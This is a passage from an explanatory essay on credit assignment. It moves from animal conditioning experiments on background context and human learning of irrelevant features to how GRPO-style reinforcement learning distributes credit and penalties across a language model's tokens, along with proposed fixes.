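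The advantage can enlarge the effect of a rare experience only if the agent has that experience. An agent that always fetches the key first never sees location 6 without the key, whichever score it learns from. Methods that learn from the records of several policies are less exposed to this problem, as Suau notes, because some of those policies will have left the usual route. Starting a few training episodes at location 6 without the key would also provide the missing cases.

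## How animals and people learn about constant backgrounds

A robot that never leaves its usual route can't find out what happens without the cues it always meets there. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls which cues and losses an animal meets, and can include trials without the usual cues. Psychologists use such experiments to study conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect an outcome, such as food or a shock, from a cue that comes before it. The closest equivalent to the hum is the experimental context, which is the chamber that surrounds the animal for the whole session, including its walls, light and smell.

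Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of shock in the presence and absence of CS*, tested whether pairing a tone with electric shocks is enough to make rats fear the tone. He measured fear by how much the tone suppressed the rats' lever pressing for food. Rats that received shocks only during the tone came to fear it. Other rats had the same chance of a shock during the tone but were equally likely to get one when it was off, and the tone did not suppress their lever pressing. In a second experiment, Rescorla used different combinations of four shock probabilities with and without the tone. Rats feared the tone more when shocks were more likely during it, and less when shocks were more likely in its absence.

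The delta rule explains this if the chamber counts as a cue. Suppose we divide the session into equal intervals, count each shock as a loss of 1, and fix the chance of a shock at 0.4 in intervals with the tone. The chamber's weight is then the intercept, equal to the average loss without the tone, and the tone's weight is 0.4 minus that average.

| Chance of shock without the tone | Chamber's weight | Tone's weight |
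|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The tone's weight is the contingency ΔP with its sign reversed. In the last row, the chamber already predicts every shock the tone could predict, so the rat has no prediction error left from which to learn to fear the tone.

### Shocks with and without a warning

If the chamber and the tone compete for association with the shock, a tone that reliably comes before the shock should make the chamber less frightening. To test this, experimenters give rats the same shocks with or without a signal beforehand, then measure how much the rats freeze in the chamber when no signal is on. Signals have reduced this freezing when rats had many trials per session, but not when they had only one, so the effect seems to need a lot of training.

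The delta rule predicts that the effect takes time to appear. Suppose a shock comes in 20% of intervals and the learning rate is 0.1. The rat with a signal is then like the robot with a water sensor, and the chamber is like the hum. After 10 intervals, the chamber's average weight is −0.12 with the signal and −0.13 without it, a difference that would be very hard to see in a rat's behaviour. After 200 intervals, the weight is −0.01 with the signal and −0.20 without it.

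Unlike the hum, the chamber is present only during the session. The rat spends the rest of the day in a home cage where it is never shocked, so it can compare the two places. Its fear of the chamber is therefore reasonable, because the chamber predicts shocks even if its walls and smell don't cause them.

### Extra water for thirsty mice

The most detailed recent test of these ideas used rewards. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained 30 thirsty mice with their heads held in place. On 40% of trials the mice smelled odour A, and on 75% of these a drop of water followed 3.5 seconds after the odour began. On 20% of trials they smelled odour B and got nothing. The remaining 40% were blank, with no odour or water. Within five sessions, the mice licked in anticipation after odour A but not after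 odour B.

Qian and colleagues then split the mice into three groups. One group continued as before. In the uncued group, water arrived without warning on 75% of the formerly blank trials. The cued group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

Odour A still led to water 75% of the time in every group. In both groups with extra water, one third of the trials without odour A had odour B and never led to water, while the other two thirds now led to water 75% of the time. The overall chance of water without odour A therefore rose from 0 to 0.5, and ΔP for odour A fell from 0.75 to 0.25. If animals responded to ΔP alone, both groups should have licked less after odour A.

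Only the uncued group licked less after odour A. The cued group licked as much as the mice with no extra water. The cued mice drank just as much as the uncued mice, so fullness does not explain the difference. The uncued mice also licked more between trials, as if they had come to expect water from the chamber. When the experimenters stopped the uncued water, licking after odour A recovered immediately.

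Competition between cues could explain this. In the cued group, odour C precedes every extra drop of water, so the animals can associate those drops with the odour. The uncued group gets the extra drops without an odour, so it can associate them only with the background.

### What the dopamine signal adds

Qian and colleagues also recorded dopamine activity in 13 of the mice. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and many neuroscientists think brief bursts of it signal the prediction error. The recordings came from the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning about rewards.

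The dopamine response to odour A fell strongly in the uncued group. The paper's abstract describes the cued group's response as unchanged, but the detailed results report a smaller but statistically significant fall, so the cued group's dopamine was slightly less stable than its licking.

TD learning can explain why the response falls even though odour A predicts water as well as before. When the odour appears and no water has yet arrived, the TD error is the discounted value just after the odour minus the value just before it. Suppose the discounted value after the odour is 0.6. If the value before it is 0.1, the error is 0.5, but if free water has raised that earlier value to 0.3, the error is only 0.3.

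This explanation depends on what the mouse represents between trials. Qian and colleagues compared four possibilities in simulations:

| Representation between trials | Predicted response to odour A | Fit to the mice |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change in either group | Poor |
| A separate state for each moment until the next odour | Similar fall in both groups | Poor |
| One constant context cue | Large fall with uncued water, smaller fall with cued water | Partial |
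| Two states, "wait" and "about to start" | Large fall with uncued water, smaller fall with cued water | Good |

The constant context cue is the closest to the hum. With this cue, the model produced the right pattern of changes, but it matched their size only when it discounted the future more steeply than earlier studies suggest animals do. With such steep discounting, the model's responses to odours were also about ten times smaller than its responses to unexpected water.

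In the best model, the Belief-State model, the mouse is never sure which of the two states it is in. Just after a trial, it believes it has to wait. As time passes, it becomes more confident that the next trial is about to start, and value rises with that confidence.

Because of discounting, the late state then gains more value in the uncued group. At the discount factor in the simulations, 0.925 for each fifth of a second, water 3.5 seconds away is worth only about a quarter as much as water now. A mouse in the uncued group might get water at the next moment, whereas a mouse in the cued group will first smell an odour and then wait. The model also makes the testable prediction that the response to odour A should fall further if the delay between odour C and its water is shorter.

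The mice's licking after odour B supports the two-state model. Odour B signalled that no reward would come for at least ten seconds. Mice in the uncued group stopped licking after it, then gradually started again during the wait, although the increase was only just statistically significant. A single context weight can't rise like this, because nothing happens during the wait to increase it.

Qian and colleagues tested whether the two-state model fits only because it was built around the task. They trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The networks received only the odours and the water, and learned from TD errors. They reproduced the main results, and the larger ones developed internal states resembling the beliefs in the hand-built model.

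All these mice were learning about water, so the evidence from them applies to losses only by analogy. If shocks work like negative rewards, unannounced shocks should lower the value of the background and so weaken the response to a cue that predicts shock, as happened with the tone in Rescorla's rats. The mouse evidence also suggests that an animal doesn't attach one fixed weight to its surroundings, since the same chamber can predict more or less depending on how long the animal has been waiting.

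Qian and colleagues suggest that the value just before a cue acts as an estimate of what would have happened without it. They compare this to the advantage in reinforcement learning, which measures the causal effect of an action if the agent can observe everything relevant and nothing confounds the comparison. A constant hum never starts, so there is no earlier value to serve as this estimate and no arrival that could change the prediction.

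### Looking backwards from the outcome

In a rival theory, an animal could wait until something important happens and then look back for its cause, instead of learning what follows each cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that this is easier in a world full of cues, because important outcomes are much rarer than the cues that might precede them.

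Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It first checks whether a cue came before the reward more often than chance would predict. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn this backward-looking measure into a forecast, and combines the two into a net contingency. Finally, it adjusts the net contingency for other possible causes.

In a simplified version of the first step, the robot's wet floor scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because it was present at every loss but on only 20% of all runs. The hum scores 1 − 1 = 0, because it was present at every loss and on every run. Unlike ΔP, this difference is defined for a constant cue. Jeong and colleagues didn't test such a cue, but a learner of this kind would have no reason to attribute the losses to the hum.

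Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests comparing their model with the prediction-error model, one of which bears directly on backgrounds. Mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse. Under the prediction-error model, the response should have shrunk slightly if the mice came to expect sugar in the chamber, because each drop would have been less surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so Jeong and colleagues doubt that the response grew just because the mice were discovering that they liked sugar.

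In another test, the mice got sugar after every cue but also got unpredictable drops of it between trials. Their dopamine response to the cue faded faster than when the experimenters stopped giving sugar altogether. This counts against TD models that represent nothing between trials, but not against models that represent that period, because a rising background value also makes the response fade.

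The later mouse experiment distinguishes the theories better because it included cued water. Adding cued or uncued water weakens the backward link from water to odour A by about the same amount, so ANCCR predicts similar falls in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the difference they had found between the groups. That is strong evidence against this version of ANCCR. The growing response to random sugar is still hard to reconcile with the simple idea that a background absorbs predictions, and an experiment on cued water doesn't resolve that problem.

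### Counting time instead of trials

To apply the delta rule, we have to decide what counts as a trial. Suppose a rat gets one unsignalled shock every ten minutes on average. If we divide the session into two-minute intervals, the chamber's weight settles at −0.2. With one-minute intervals it settles at −0.1, even though the rat's experience is the same.

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, object that there is no principled way to make this choice. They propose that animals measure durations, count outcomes and work out rates. What an animal learns from a signal then depends on its informativeness:

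informativeness = rate of outcomes in the period it signals ÷ overall rate in the chamber

The natural logarithm of this ratio is the information the signal gives about how long the wait will be. For the robot, losses occur at a rate of 1 per run on a wet floor and 0.2 per run overall, so the ratio is 5 and the information is about 1.6. Because the hum is always on, the loss rate with the hum is the same as the overall rate. The ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the hum provides no information.

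The end of a cue can be informative too. Balsam and colleagues gave rats food at random times, but never while a tone was on. Every rat came to search for food more in the gaps between tones. On average, searching during the tone hardly changed, although one might expect the rats to learn to stop.

The lengths of the tones and gaps strongly affected how well the rats learned to tell them apart. With 80-second tones and 20-second gaps, the rate of food in the gaps is five times the overall rate. Lengthening the gaps to 80 seconds lowers this ratio to 2, even though each gap then contains more food. Shortening the tones to 20 seconds while keeping 20-second gaps also gives a ratio of 2. The rats learned best when the ratio was 5. If learning simply built up with each food pellet in the gaps, longer gaps should have improved it, but they made it worse.

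This account divides credit between cues by adding up rates, but when a hum is constant, there is no loss rate without the hum to use for comparison, which is also the problem with ΔP. The timing account can show that the hum gives no information about when losses will come, but it still can't determine how much of the loss rate is due to the hum.

### Does behaviour reveal the value of a cue?

All of these theories need to link what an animal has learned to what it does. Researchers often assume that an animal responds to a cue in proportion to the cue's value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a preprint by Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), challenges this assumption, partly by reanalysing the data from the odour task.

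Odour A led to water equally often throughout, so its value should have stayed the same, but licking and the dopamine response both fell in the uncued group. Hennig and colleagues propose that the dopamine burst directly drives licking as well as helping the mouse learn.

If so, dopamine and licking should be linked from one trial to the next. On the last day of the original training, when the mice already knew the task well, they licked more after odour A on trials where it had produced a larger dopamine response, with an average correlation of 0.33. Other datasets showed the same tendency. Between trials, mice licked more after spontaneous dopamine peaks during the original training and in the uncued group, but not in the cued group.

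A correlation could also arise if a mouse smelled the odour better on some trials, which would raise both its dopamine and its estimate of value. In simulations, this produced a similar but weaker pattern. Hennig and colleagues also draw on experiments that used light to switch dopamine neurons on or off. The results of switching them on fit either explanation. In other studies, switching them off while the cue was present reduced licking.

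If this argument is right, an animal may respond less to a cue because it has raised the value of the background, rather than lowered the value of the cue. The argument is based on rewards and licking, so it may not apply to fear. Still, it is a reason to be careful about treating Rescorla's suppression scores as direct measurements of a weight.

### When cues fail to compete

When the robot has a water sensor, the weight it gives the hum recovers because both cues share one prediction error. Animals don't always learn this way. Competition between cues weakens under massed training, where the gaps between trials are short, typically less than twice the length of the cue. Researchers have reported this in rats, pigeons and people.

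In *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in rats, with 10-second cues, gaps of about 10 seconds and a sugar reward. Some rats started each trial by poking their nose into a hole. Each of these rats had a passive partner that received the same cues and rewards at the same times but had no control over them.

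One of their tests makes competing and non-competing learners behave in opposite ways. Cue X led to sugar 75% of the time, but only when it appeared with cue A, which also led to sugar by itself. Cue Y led to sugar 25% of the time, but only when it appeared alone and never when it appeared with cue B, which never led to sugar by itself.

A learner with a separate error for each cue would give X a weight of 0.75 and Y a weight of 0.25, because those are their average rewards. The delta rule with a shared error, ignoring the chamber, attributes X's rewards to A and some of Y's missing rewards to B, so the weights settle at 0 for X and about 0.57 for Y. By the end of training, the rats that started their own trials responded more to Y than to X, as the shared-error rule predicts. Their passive partners did not, and at one point they responded slightly more to X.

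A blocking experiment, which paired a new cue with one that already predicted sugar, gave a matching result. The rats that had control learned less about the new cue than about a comparison cue, while the passive rats responded equally to both.

If the robot's cues stopped competing, the hum would keep its full penalty of −0.2 even with a perfect water sensor. The wet floor's weight would settle at −1, so the robot would forecast −1.2 on wet runs. More experience would not help, since each weight would already match the average loss in its cue's presence. Kang and colleagues showed that an animal can have all the evidence needed to rule out a cue and still fail to use it. But they used rewards, and cues that came and went, so they did not show that massed training makes rats attribute losses to a constant background.

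Choosing when each trial began helped these rats, whereas in learning traps an agent's own choices keep it from seeing the evidence it needs. The two findings are compatible because the rats couldn't choose which cues a trial contained, so their choices didn't limit what they saw.

### Familiar backgrounds may attract less blame

Animals might be slower to fear a background that has been harmless for a long time, because it is familiar. They learn more slowly about a cue they have already met many times with no consequence, a finding known as latent inhibition. A rat that has often heard a tone when nothing followed needs more pairings of the tone with a shock to become afraid of it than a rat for which the tone is new.

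The basic delta rule doesn't predict this. While nothing follows the tone, there is no error, so the tone's weight stays at 0. When shocks begin, the rat should learn as quickly as if it had never heard the tone. A common explanation is that the animal stops paying attention to uninformative cues, which corresponds to a lower learning rate for those cues in the rule.

If long familiarity had cut the hum's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the hum's average weight would dip to only about −0.05 with a water sensor, instead of −0.14. Without a sensor, it would be about −0.04 after 21 runs instead of −0.18, but would still end at −0.2 if the hum were the only cue. If there were also an intercept with a learning rate of 0.1, the hum would end with only one eleventh of the total, or about −0.02. Familiarity therefore delays the hum's negative weight, and removes most of it only if something else,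 such as an intercept, can account for the base rate.

Some familiarity with a place can have the opposite effect. Rats that get a shock immediately on entering a chamber later show little or no fear of it, while rats that have a few minutes there first freeze a good deal. They seem to need time to learn what the place is like before they can connect it with the shock. Researchers who study fear of a background therefore have to consider an animal's earlier experience. For example, Maes (1996), in *Contextual Fear after Signalled versus Unsignalled Shocks*, gave rats different amounts of experience with the chamber and the signal before the shocks began.

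### People who know that a cue is irrelevant

Unlike people, who can be told which cues matter, animals have to learn this from experience. But people still give value to features that they know have no effect. Psychologists call this outcome-irrelevant learning.

In *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, Ben-Artzi, Luria and Shahar (2022) had 174 people choose one card from each pair they were shown. Each choice won one play pound or nothing, and the chance of winning depended on the card. People chose the left or right card by pressing the matching key, but the computer shuffled the cards between sides, so the key could not affect the chance of winning. Participants read this in the instructions and had to get a perfect score on a quiz about them before starting.

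To isolate the value of the key, Ben-Artzi and colleagues followed each choice with a choice between two different cards, so the previous card's outcome could not help people choose. People still pressed the same key again more often after a win (48% of the time) than after no win (45%). Both figures are below 50% because people tended to switch keys anyway. The effect is small, and only about 55% of participants showed it.

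People with a larger working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, showed less outcome-irrelevant learning. Ben-Artzi and colleagues measured working-memory capacity by asking people to remember coloured squares, and found a correlation of −0.31 between the two. Capacity did not predict how often people chose the better card, so people with more capacity were not just better at the whole task.

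If working memory blocks irrelevant learning, filling it up should increase that learning. In some parts of the experiment, people remembered four coloured squares while they chose cards. The last outcome influenced which key they pressed by 3.4 percentage points under this load and 2.2 without it, but the data were too uncertain to show whether load has any effect. Remembering colours may not use the resources that keep track of left and right. Some other ability, such as filtering out distractions, may also explain the original correlation.

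*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, the 2026 study of irrelevant locations, examined whether better explanations or more practice would help, and what harm the error does. Some participants heard a story in which a wizard buys coloured leaves and the wind determines the side on which each leaf lands. This explained why location was irrelevant, but locations still gained value. Locations also gained value over three days and 600 trials of practice, and the last outcome influenced the choice of location more strongly on the third day than on the first. When the experimenters made location relevant and colour irrelevant, people gave value to the colours.

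The researchers described each choice with a weighted score, in which λ is the weight people give to the relevant feature:

score = λ × value of colour + (1 − λ) × value of location

The typical λ was 0.94 for people who heard the story in the first experiment. It was 0.83 on the third day of the longer experiment, although the fall over the three days was not clear-cut. Suppose the better leaf has a learned value of 0.6 and is on a side with a value of 0.2, while the worse leaf has a learned value of 0.5 and is on a side with a value of 0.8. At λ = 0.94, the better leaf scores higher, with 0.576 against 0.518. At λ = 0.83, the worse leaf scores higher, with 0.551 against 0.532.

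People with a lower λ chose the better option less often and earned smaller bonuses. The correlation between λ and accuracy was 0.41 in the first experiment. The correlation alone doesn't show that irrelevant learning caused the losses, but simulated players with a lower λ also did worse, because the locations added noise to their choices.

The model has a separate prediction error for each feature, so learning the value of a colour doesn't correct the value of a location. If people learn this way, that would help explain why practice didn't remove the error. Each win or failure would keep changing the value of the chosen location, however well the person knew the colours.

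These experiments used wins and missed wins, and their irrelevant cues varied from trial to trial. Avoiding a key after a missed win is at most a mild form of blame. The same tasks could not have shown whether people learn a value for a constant cue. If people had to press the same key for both cards, the key's value would add equally to both options and so would not affect their choice, just as the hum does not affect the choice between two humming corridors. To detect that value, an experimenter would have to let people refuse to play, as the robot does when it stays at its dock.

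## How language-model training can penalise harmless tokens

The key presses in those card games were harmless actions that received some of the credit for each outcome. A language model in training can take thousands of such actions before it receives a single score. Each action is writing one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's policy is the probability it gives each possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far. If the finished answer is wrong, the most common training methods penalise all of its tokens equally.

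Penalising a token means lowering its probability at the place where the model wrote it. This differs from giving the hum a negative weight, because a token is first an action the model takes. Once written, the token also becomes a cue, because it is part of the text on which the model bases its next choice.

### One score for a whole answer

In policy-gradient training, the model writes an answer, a scorer gives it a reward, and the training program makes each token in the answer more or less probable in proportion to an advantage computed from that reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program can check such answers fairly reliably, but a learned scorer can add errors.

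Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used method of this kind. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it.

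Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this uniform credit from two features of the method. The reward comes only at the end and is not discounted, so the total future reward is the same at every token. GRPO also calculates one baseline per prompt, so the advantage does not depend on a token's position, and a decisive step gets the same credit as a filler word.

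Mishra and colleagues then trained the model Nemotron-4B on school maths problems, using groups of two, four and eight answers. They measured how many independent directions the answers' contributions to an update covered, and found about two for every group size. Two is the maximum for a group of two, so the result is informative mainly for groups of eight, where there could have been seven. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which the researchers attribute to a better estimate of the direction that separates success from failure.

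Suppose all four answers begin with the word "To". Only the prompt comes before it, so the four updates to its probability differ only in the advantage that multiplies each one. The advantages add up to +1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the updates cancel. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, which means a shared first token gets no net push. The same is true of the second token if the first two are identical, and so on until the answers diverge. Subtracting the group mean has the same effect on "To" as reward centring had on the hum. With no baseline and a reward of −1 for each failure, the two wrong answers would make "To" less likely, and nothing in that group would offset the change.

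An update hardly changes the score of a chosen token that was already almost certain. According to a formula in *RAVEC* (2026) for a model's last layer, the change in a chosen token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. It is zero at a probability of exactly 1, so a strictly constant token can't lose probability through its own update, whereas the delta rule did give a strictly constant hum a negative weight.

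Some methods skip near-certain tokens. One of those compared in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores every token with a probability of at least 0.9. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method, Lopti, that gives unlikely tokens less weight because their large gradients would otherwise dominate the update. Without this adjustment, an unusual but harmless phrase in a failed answer can be penalised much more than the routine words around it.

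### Dividing by length upsets the balance

The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer, then averages over the group. This breaks the cancellation. Suppose the two correct answers have 200 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 100. The shared first token then gets a coefficient of

¼ × (1/200 + 1/200 − 1/100 − 1/100) = −0.0025

That is as large as the penalty on a token that appears in only one of the wrong answers. The word "To" loses probability because the wrong answers happened to be short.

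If the wrong answers are the long ones, the sign flips and the shared token gets +0.0025. This may be the more common case, since *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when a small model was trained with this version of GRPO. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) identifies the general problem that advantages that sum to zero usually stop doing so once each answer has its own scaling factor.

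Two well-known fixes, DAPO and Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), restore the cancellation for a shared first token. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave out length division.

But *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that dividing by the total still gives penalties more weight than rewards when wrong answers are longer, because they contain more tokens to penalise. It proposes centring the advantages over all the tokens in the group instead of over the answers. To compare the three rules, suppose there are two correct answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 200 each. Suppose also that a filler word such as "so" makes up one in twenty tokens in each answer, and that the model faces the same choice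 each time the word occurs.

| Rule | Net coefficient, shared first token | Net coefficient, filler word |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by each answer's length | +0.0025 | 0 |
| Divide by the group's total tokens | 0 | −0.017 |
| Centre over all tokens, then divide by the total | +0.0024 | 0 |

Each rule protects only one of the two kinds of harmless token. When each answer gets a single number, no rule that credits the correct answers and penalises the wrong ones can put zeros in both columns of this example.

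Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a difficulty bias. If seven answers out of eight are correct, the lone wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. A harmless phrase that appears only in that answer receives the same −2.65. Dr. GRPO also removes this division, which changes the two advantages to −0.875 and −0.5. According to *A First-Principles Derivation*, removing it makes the gradient noisier.

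### Random blame and systematic blame

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe uniform credit as a mixture of signal and noise. To analyse it, they assume that an answer's advantage is the sum of contributions from its individual tokens. Each token's update should depend only on that token's contribution, but GRPO uses the whole sum. They call the other tokens' contributions aliased credit. If 1,000 tokens made independent contributions of equal variance, aliased credit would account for 99.9% of the variance in each token's signal.

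This kind of noise averages out. Suppose a phrase appears in a quarter of all answers, correct or wrong, and each group has four of each. Over 1,000 groups, the advantages attached to the phrase have an expected total of 0, with a standard deviation of about 39. If the phrase instead appears in 10% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, it is just as common overall, but the expected total is −1,200.

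A harmless phrase such as "let me try another way" can still be more common in wrong answers. The model might take a wrong turn early in an answer, which then causes both the phrase and the failure. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that phrases announcing a change of approach were 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong answers than in correct ones, in all the models they tested. Wrong answers also tend to be longer, but among 960 answers to competition problems, they contained more repeated calculations and more remarks such as "can't be right" even when compared with correct answers of similar length.

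Part of this association between doubt and failure probably comes from hard problems, which produce both. GRPO removes that part because it compares answers only with others to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, all their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A wrong turn in the reasoning can also produce both doubt and failure, but GRPO doesn't remove its effect because some answers to a prompt can contain a wrong turn while others don't.

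Even then, a total of −1,200 doesn't mean that the phrase will disappear, because its alternatives receive penalties too. Suppose that after a wrong turn the model writes "wait" with probability 0.8, and that the answer fails either way. When the model writes "wait", the penalty lowers the score for that word by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When it writes something else, the penalty on the other word raises the score for "wait" by 0.8. Averaged over all possible samples, the change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. So policy-gradient training doesn't, on average, change the score for a phrase that makes no difference to the outcome, provided that the penalties are equal.

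In practice, training may penalise harmless tokens. When each answer's loss is divided by its length, a harmless phrase that halves the length of a failed answer doubles the penalty per token, and so loses probability on average. A phrase that makes failed answers longer gains probability for the same reason. Small samples can also cause problems, as they did in Suau's corridor tasks. If the model almost always writes "wait", a short training run may contain many small penalties and none of the rare large corrections that would offset them.

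The choice of comparison group can also cause harmless tokens to be penalised. *ViRA* (2026) considers training on several versions of the same input with one baseline for all of them. If the model always answers "1987", which is right for version A and wrong for version B, every answer to A has an advantage of +1 and every answer to B has −1. Training then penalises every token written for B, even those that describe the input accurately. *ViRA* avoids this by making the advantages sum to zero within each version.

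Lee and colleagues tried to penalise only the unproductive part of an answer. Their method, DASH, finds the points where the model commits to an intermediate answer and compares each one with the true answer. Text leading to a correct intermediate answer gets credit and text leading to a wrong one gets a penalty, even within the same response. On four mathematics tests, adding DASH raised the average score from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO and from 58.13% to 59.45% with Dr. GRPO. The DASH model's correct answers contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as the GRPO model's (0.92 against 0.47 per answer). Expressions of doubt can evidently be part of a successful correction, so a flat penalty on them is a poor idea.

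### When penalties spill over onto correct answers

The credit and penalty for a shared token cancel only when the preceding text is identical. Once two answers differ by even one word, a correct step that appears later in both has a slightly different context in each, so its credit in one answer no longer exactly offsets its penalty in the other.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the result by having three small language models answer each mathematics question eight times and keeping only questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the model's original parameters, made a single GRPO update, and checked how the probability of the correct answers had changed. Some became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. Length division did not cause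 this, because they used the version that divides by total tokens.

Setting all the negative advantages to zero usually increased the likelihood of the correct answers much more, in many cases several times as much. Some of this increase is arithmetic. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, removing the penalties changes the total advantage on a shared opening token from 0 to +2. The correct answers then become more likely even if the update does nothing to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

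Penalties were useful overall. After full training, a model trained without them averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The problem was penalising every part of a wrong answer. On the questions where correct answers gained least, the wrong answers were often nearly right or gave the right result in the wrong format. One question asked how many numbers are both odd and a prime below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The penalties that most harmed the correct answers fell on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were part of valid steps.

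Deng and colleagues found that penalising a token in a wrong answer harms correct answers more when the model's internal state and prediction error at that token both resemble those at some point in a correct answer. Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong answer by this expected harm and reduces the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens. In the single-update test, it helped the correct answers much more than sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens did.

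In full training, NTHR raised the average test score by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO, in models with up to three billion parameters. The smallest gain could easily be luck, because one of the five tests has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer on it adds almost 0.7 points to the average.

### Giving tokens unequal credit

Li and colleagues' method, outcome-grounded advantage reshaping (OAR), estimates how much each token matters by replacing it with a blank and recalculating the probabilities that the model gives to possible final answers. The size of the change is the token's importance. OAR then rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response and converts them into weights. With a threshold of 0.4, a token of importance 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25, and one of importance 0.7 gets a weight of 2. OAR then adjusts the weights so that they average 1 and multiplies each by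 the response's advantage.

This test is similar to switching off the ventilation and seeing what changes. A filler word that doesn't affect the final answer receives little blame for that answer. But the test measures what the model relies on rather than what makes an answer correct, so a misleading word that the model relies on would also count as important.

OAR raised one seven-billion-parameter model's average over eight mathematics test scores from 51.3 with GRPO to 53.7, and another's from 57.3 to 59.5. Random weights brought no improvement, so the gain depends on which tokens get the credit. Testing every token makes training take 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO. A faster version, which estimates all the importances from a single backward pass, takes 1.4 times as long and achieves most of the gain, with averages of 53.2 and 59.2. Both versions depend on careful settings. When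 Li and colleagues only boosted important tokens, without reducing the weight of the others, training became unstable and accuracy on one test fell to 61.3%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, look for tokens that deserve less credit by changing the prompt. They take a finished answer and recalculate each token's log-probability twice, once after telling the model that the solution is brilliant and correct, and once after telling it that the solution is terrible and wrong. A token's sensitivity is the larger of the two changes.

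In 400 answers, over 90% of the tokens that both messages clearly affected moved in the same direction under both, although one might expect the messages to have opposite effects. The large changes were mostly in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical symbols hardly moved. He and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as a sign that a word is replaceable. Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), keeps a weight of 1 for tokens with a sensitivity below 0.05 and lowers the weight towards 0.8 for more sensitive tokens. At a sensitivity of 0.15, for example, the weight is about 0.87. CSCR then rescales the weights in each answer to average 1.

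Compared with GRPO, CSCR raised the average score on five competition tests from 49.0 to 53.7 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 71.2 to 73.3 for one with four billion. It requires two extra scoring passes per answer but no extra text generation. Reducing the credit for sensitive words further, towards 0.5 or 0, made training collapse, probably because the model still needs connecting words to write coherently. Slightly increasing their credit also improved on GRPO, though by less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these words simply get too much credit.

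Neither OAR nor CSCR guarantees that the advantages of a shared opening token sum to zero. Suppose the weights before rescaling average 0.98 in the correct answers and 0.95 in the wrong ones, because the wrong answers contain more words like "Wait". Rescaling raises the weight of an opening "To" from 1 to 1.02 in the correct answers and 1.05 in the wrong ones. In a group of two correct and two wrong answers of equal length, the token's total advantage is about −0.06 instead of 0. The error is small, but it stays negative as long as the wrong answers contain more of the sensitive words.

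Resets deal with shared text more directly. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) first generate an ordinary GRPO group. They then ask the model to find the first faulty step in a wrong answer, and keep only the text before that step. The model writes a new group of continuations from there, and the training program calculates advantages within this group. It trains the model only on the tokens written after the reset, so the shared text gets no credit or blame from the new group, however long the continuations are. *R³L* (2026) also masks the shared beginning, on the grounds that identical text can't show which continuation was better.

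The new comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the continuations share everything before the reset. Within each continuation, though, one advantage still applies to every token, as does the advantage in the ordinary group.

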